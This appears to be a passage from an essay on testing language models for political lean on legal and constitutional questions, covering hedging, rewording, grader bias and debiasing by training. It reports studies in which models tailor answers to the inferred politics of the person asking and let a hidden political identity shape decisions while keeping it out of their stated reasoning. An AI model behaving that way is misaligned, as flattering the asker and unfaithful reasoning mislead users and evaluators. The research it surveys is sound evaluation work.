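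Free-text tests can miss a lean that forced choices would reveal. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) asked Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to finish 84 sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be...". After post-training, the model responded to the political ones with balanced summaries. Tam suggests that the left lean in earlier studies may be an artefact of forced choices. That explanation is less convincing for court cases, because a judge has to rule for somebody. If a model usually takes the liberal side when it must choose, its lean matters to anyone who asks it to decide a case.

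The lean a test finds also depends on how concrete its questions are. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* put 75 policy questions to 66 models, which agreed less with Swiss members of parliament the further right those members were. On actual referendums, the nine models tested agreed most with centrist parties. A constitutional test should therefore give models the facts of a case rather than a slogan to accept or reject.

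A combined format avoids some of these problems. The model first states current law, or says that it is unsettled, then gives the best case for each side, and finally rules for one party. The examiner can judge the two cases by Anthropic's standard that a model should describe each side's views in ways that side would recognise and support. Setting out both arguments may change the ruling, so the examiner should also ask for a ruling alone on a sample of the questions.

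A model that always hedges can pass a carelessly designed test. If it answers both versions of every mirrored case by saying that the issue is complex and people disagree, its answers show no inconsistency and no net lean.

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) made the same request about opposed subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, and scored the responses in two ways. One score measures whether the tone and framing match across the pair, and the other measures whether each response does what the user asked. A model that hedges everywhere does well on the first score and badly on the second, while a model that enthusiastically argues whatever the user requests does the reverse.

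Settled questions in a constitutional test make hedging easy to detect, because "it depends" is a wrong answer to them. Including open questions, to which "unsettled" is the right answer, keeps the test fair to cautious models. On contested questions, the examiner should report how often the model takes a position and, whenever it hedges, ask it for a ruling.

Suppose a model hedges on 60 of the 100 balanced questions and splits the other 40 evenly, so it appears to have no lean. When the examiner insists on a ruling for the 60, the model gives 42 liberal answers and 18 conservative ones. Its conservative total is then 20 + 18 = 38, the same as model A's, so its hedging had hidden a lean of 12 points.

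Hedging on only one side of a question is itself a lean. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which tests how models treat countries in international conflicts, counts a refusal as unequal treatment if it occurs for only one of the two countries. The same rule would flag a model that readily argues for gun control but declines to argue for gun rights.

### A lean has to survive rewording

For *Not ready for the bench*, Abhishek Purushothama and colleagues asked 15 models about 138 insurance disputes that depended on the ordinary meaning of a term, such as whether a damaged GPS unit counted as a car "accessory". They asked each question in nine ways, by reversing "yes or no", adding "not", asking whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, or offering lettered options. The model reached the same conclusion all nine times in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

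With the plain yes-or-no wording, six of the models each gave the same answer to at least 127 of the 138 disputes, so they were hardly responding to the facts.

That result is less serious for good models than it looks. Some wordings were confusing, such as whether the model disagreed that somebody was not covered. Several models were very small or had no post-training. GPT-4, the most consistent model, reached the same conclusion on at least eight of the nine wordings in about half of the disputes, and on at least seven in 91% of them.

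The models also matched people's judgements only weakly. About 30 people had judged each dispute, and the researchers compared the share who thought the policyholder was covered with each model's probabilities. GPT-4 did best, with an R² of 0.60 on the plain wording, meaning its probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation in people's judgements. From those probabilities, the researchers could predict the majority's view in 83% of disputes, compared with 61% for always predicting "covered". No other model did as well, and most did far worse.

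The study tested 15 models, none of them reasoning models, on insurance contracts rather than constitutions, so its exact figures may not apply to current systems or constitutional questions. But the danger that the researchers call "prompt shopping" does apply. A litigant could reword a question until a model gave the answer they wanted, and an examiner could do the same until the answers showed a lean.

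A lean should count only if it persists when the questions are reworded and reordered. The examiner writes several versions of every question in advance, with the parties swapped, the options reversed, and "which side should lose?" instead of "which side should win?". The lean counts if it points the same way in every version and its average is larger than chance would explain.

A test could count a lean only if it has the same direction in every version. Liberal leans of 12, 10, 14 and 8 points across four versions would meet this rule. Liberal leans of 20, 18 and 9 points and a conservative lean of 3 points would not, although both sets average a liberal lean of 11 points. Requiring every answer to stay the same would be too strict, because answers can change in both directions without altering the overall lean. The same-direction rule will still miss some real leans of two or three points,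 since chance can easily reverse their direction in one version.

The examiner should also vary who appears to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ sharply. These are the shares of questions on which the models' answers were closer to Democrats':

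| Who was asking | Closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nobody identified | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The models gave an academic researcher about the same answers as an unidentified person. When asked which answer the unidentified person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that ordinary tests partly measure how models accommodate the person they think is testing them.

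The shift may be exaggerated because the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", which a model could read as an instruction to answer like one. Still, a legal answer shouldn't depend on the asker's party under either reading. A constitutional test could present the same case to a model on behalf of a progressive legal group, a conservative one and no one. A lean that changes sides with the asker is a serious fault, but it differs from a constant lean, so the report should list the two separately.

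### Who marks the answers

A program can count a model's rulings, but someone has to judge whether the model has stated the law accurately and argued both sides equally well, and whoever does this may have a lean too.

Blind marking hides the model's name and, where possible, the parties' identities. In *Poli-Bias*, a Claude model marked answers from other companies' models. It had to support each score with quotations and name the country that any inconsistency favoured. The researchers then hid the countries' names, repeated the marking with a model from another company, and had two people mark 50 pairs without seeing the models' scores. Hiding the names made little difference, and both model graders ranked the tested models consistently. Blinding is harder in constitutional cases because an argument about abortion is recognisable even without the parties' names.

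Markers should not rely on a model's explanation to decide whether politics influenced its answer. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), researchers told a model to answer as a Democrat or a Republican while keeping that identity out of its reasoning. The model never mentioned the identity, but its decisions were affected at least about as much as when the model was allowed to mention it.

A politically mixed panel helps if its members' leans offset one another. *PoliticsBench* uses three model graders chosen for their apparent political spread, with Grok 4.1 on the right, GPT-4.1 mini on the left and Claude 3.7 Sonnet between them. The panel gave a left-leaning control answer +50.1 and a right-leaning one −62.3, but it still placed the balanced one to the left of zero. Averaging the scores can't correct an error that all three graders share. A better test would use dozens of control answers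 that lawyers from both sides had accepted as balanced. Even then, a score of zero may be unattainable, since OpenAI found that its own reference answers, written as examples of objectivity, didn't score zero for bias.

People can form the panel instead. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 Americans compared anonymised answers from 24 models on 30 political issues. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. That agreement is more persuasive than a verdict from either party alone. But most people can't tell whether an answer states the law correctly, so a constitutional test needs lawyers, which makes it slower and more expensive.

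It is also hard to choose models for a mixed panel. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Americans judged Grok the most left-wing model on contentious questions, whereas *PoliticsBench* placed it furthest to the right. The two studies used different tasks and may have tested different versions of Grok. An examiner should therefore publish each marker's scores separately, so that readers can see whether the result depends on any one marker.

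Rankings seem to change less than scores do when the grader changes. Phan and colleagues had four models from different companies grade the same responses, and the model they had trained themselves got the best combined score from every grader. But its score for matching tone ranged from 45% to 62%, depending on the grader.

### Reducing the lean in the model

Instructions are the cheapest way to reduce a lean. In the Polarization Research Lab study, a short prompt asking for neutrality significantly reduced the left lean that people perceived, particularly among Republicans. Part of such an improvement may come from hedging, though. Phan and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 with and without the instructions on even-handedness that Anthropic adds to its own chat service:

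| | Without instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Matching tone and framing | 39.3% | 50.8% |
| Helpfulness | 64.3% | 52.4% |
| Average | 51.8% | 51.6% |

The model treated the two sides more alike but also did less of what users asked.

When an instruction names a method of interpretation, the person who describes that method can introduce a lean, as Coan and Surden's two descriptions of originalism showed. Naming a method is useful because it makes the choice of method visible, but nobody seems to have shown that it makes models less partisan.

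Balanced post-training has produced better results. Phan and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on about 1,000 prompts. On half of them, the training rewarded the model for doing what users asked, whichever side they favoured. The other half were questions about political topics, and a grader compared each response with a left-leaning and a right-leaning example. A response midway between the examples earned 4 points, a slightly slanted one 2 and a strongly slanted one 1. Those points were tripled if the response was substantive, left unchanged if it hedged and reduced to zero if it was useless. A balanced, substantive response therefore earned 12 points, a slightly slanted but substantive one 6, and a balanced hedge 4.

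The model's score rose from 21% to 62% for matching tone and from 52% to 95% for helpfulness. Its score on Anthropic's separate test of even-handedness also rose, from 82% to 98%, so the model had learned more than the graders' habits on one kind of prompt.

When the model had to choose between policies, however, it stayed on the left, moving only from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale that puts Joe Biden at −9.4 and Donald Trump at +9.7. Phan and colleagues were mainly trying to change how the model treats each side, not which policies it chooses. A model could therefore write equally good briefs for both sides in a constitutional case and still tend to rule for one of them.

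The method also defines balance as the midpoint between two examples. A model wrote those examples, so if the left-leaning one is milder than the right-leaning one, the midpoint will be off-centre. The same reward could also teach a model to blur a clear holding if applied carelessly to law. For example, an answer halfway between the majority and the dissent in Dobbs would misstate current law.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary post-training hides political differences without removing them. Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in Llama's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. Across the 84 prompts, the base model's scores on that direction covered a range of 1.75, compared with 0.40 after post-training. When Tam artificially strengthened features linked to partisan arguments, the base model's text became partisan, but the post-trained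 model's text stayed balanced. In earlier work, however, strengthening the whole direction had made the post-trained model produce partisan text, so post-training had not removed the political information.

This was one small model from 2024. A model also needs to know what partisans say in order to write the best case for each side or predict a justice's vote. That knowledge becomes a lean only if it affects the model's own rulings.

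*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* cites findings that additional preference training reduces explicit social bias but not implicit bias. In one study it describes, models showed little prejudice when a prompt named a person's race, but substantial prejudice when the person's dialect suggested it. Training against political bias could likewise reduce explicit bias and leave implicit bias in place.

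To check whether an intervention has worked, a developer should run the test before and after it, require the model to give rulings, and vary the asker's politics. If the model becomes even-handed only in the mirrored cases with obvious political cues, the training has probably only changed how it handles topics it recognises as political.
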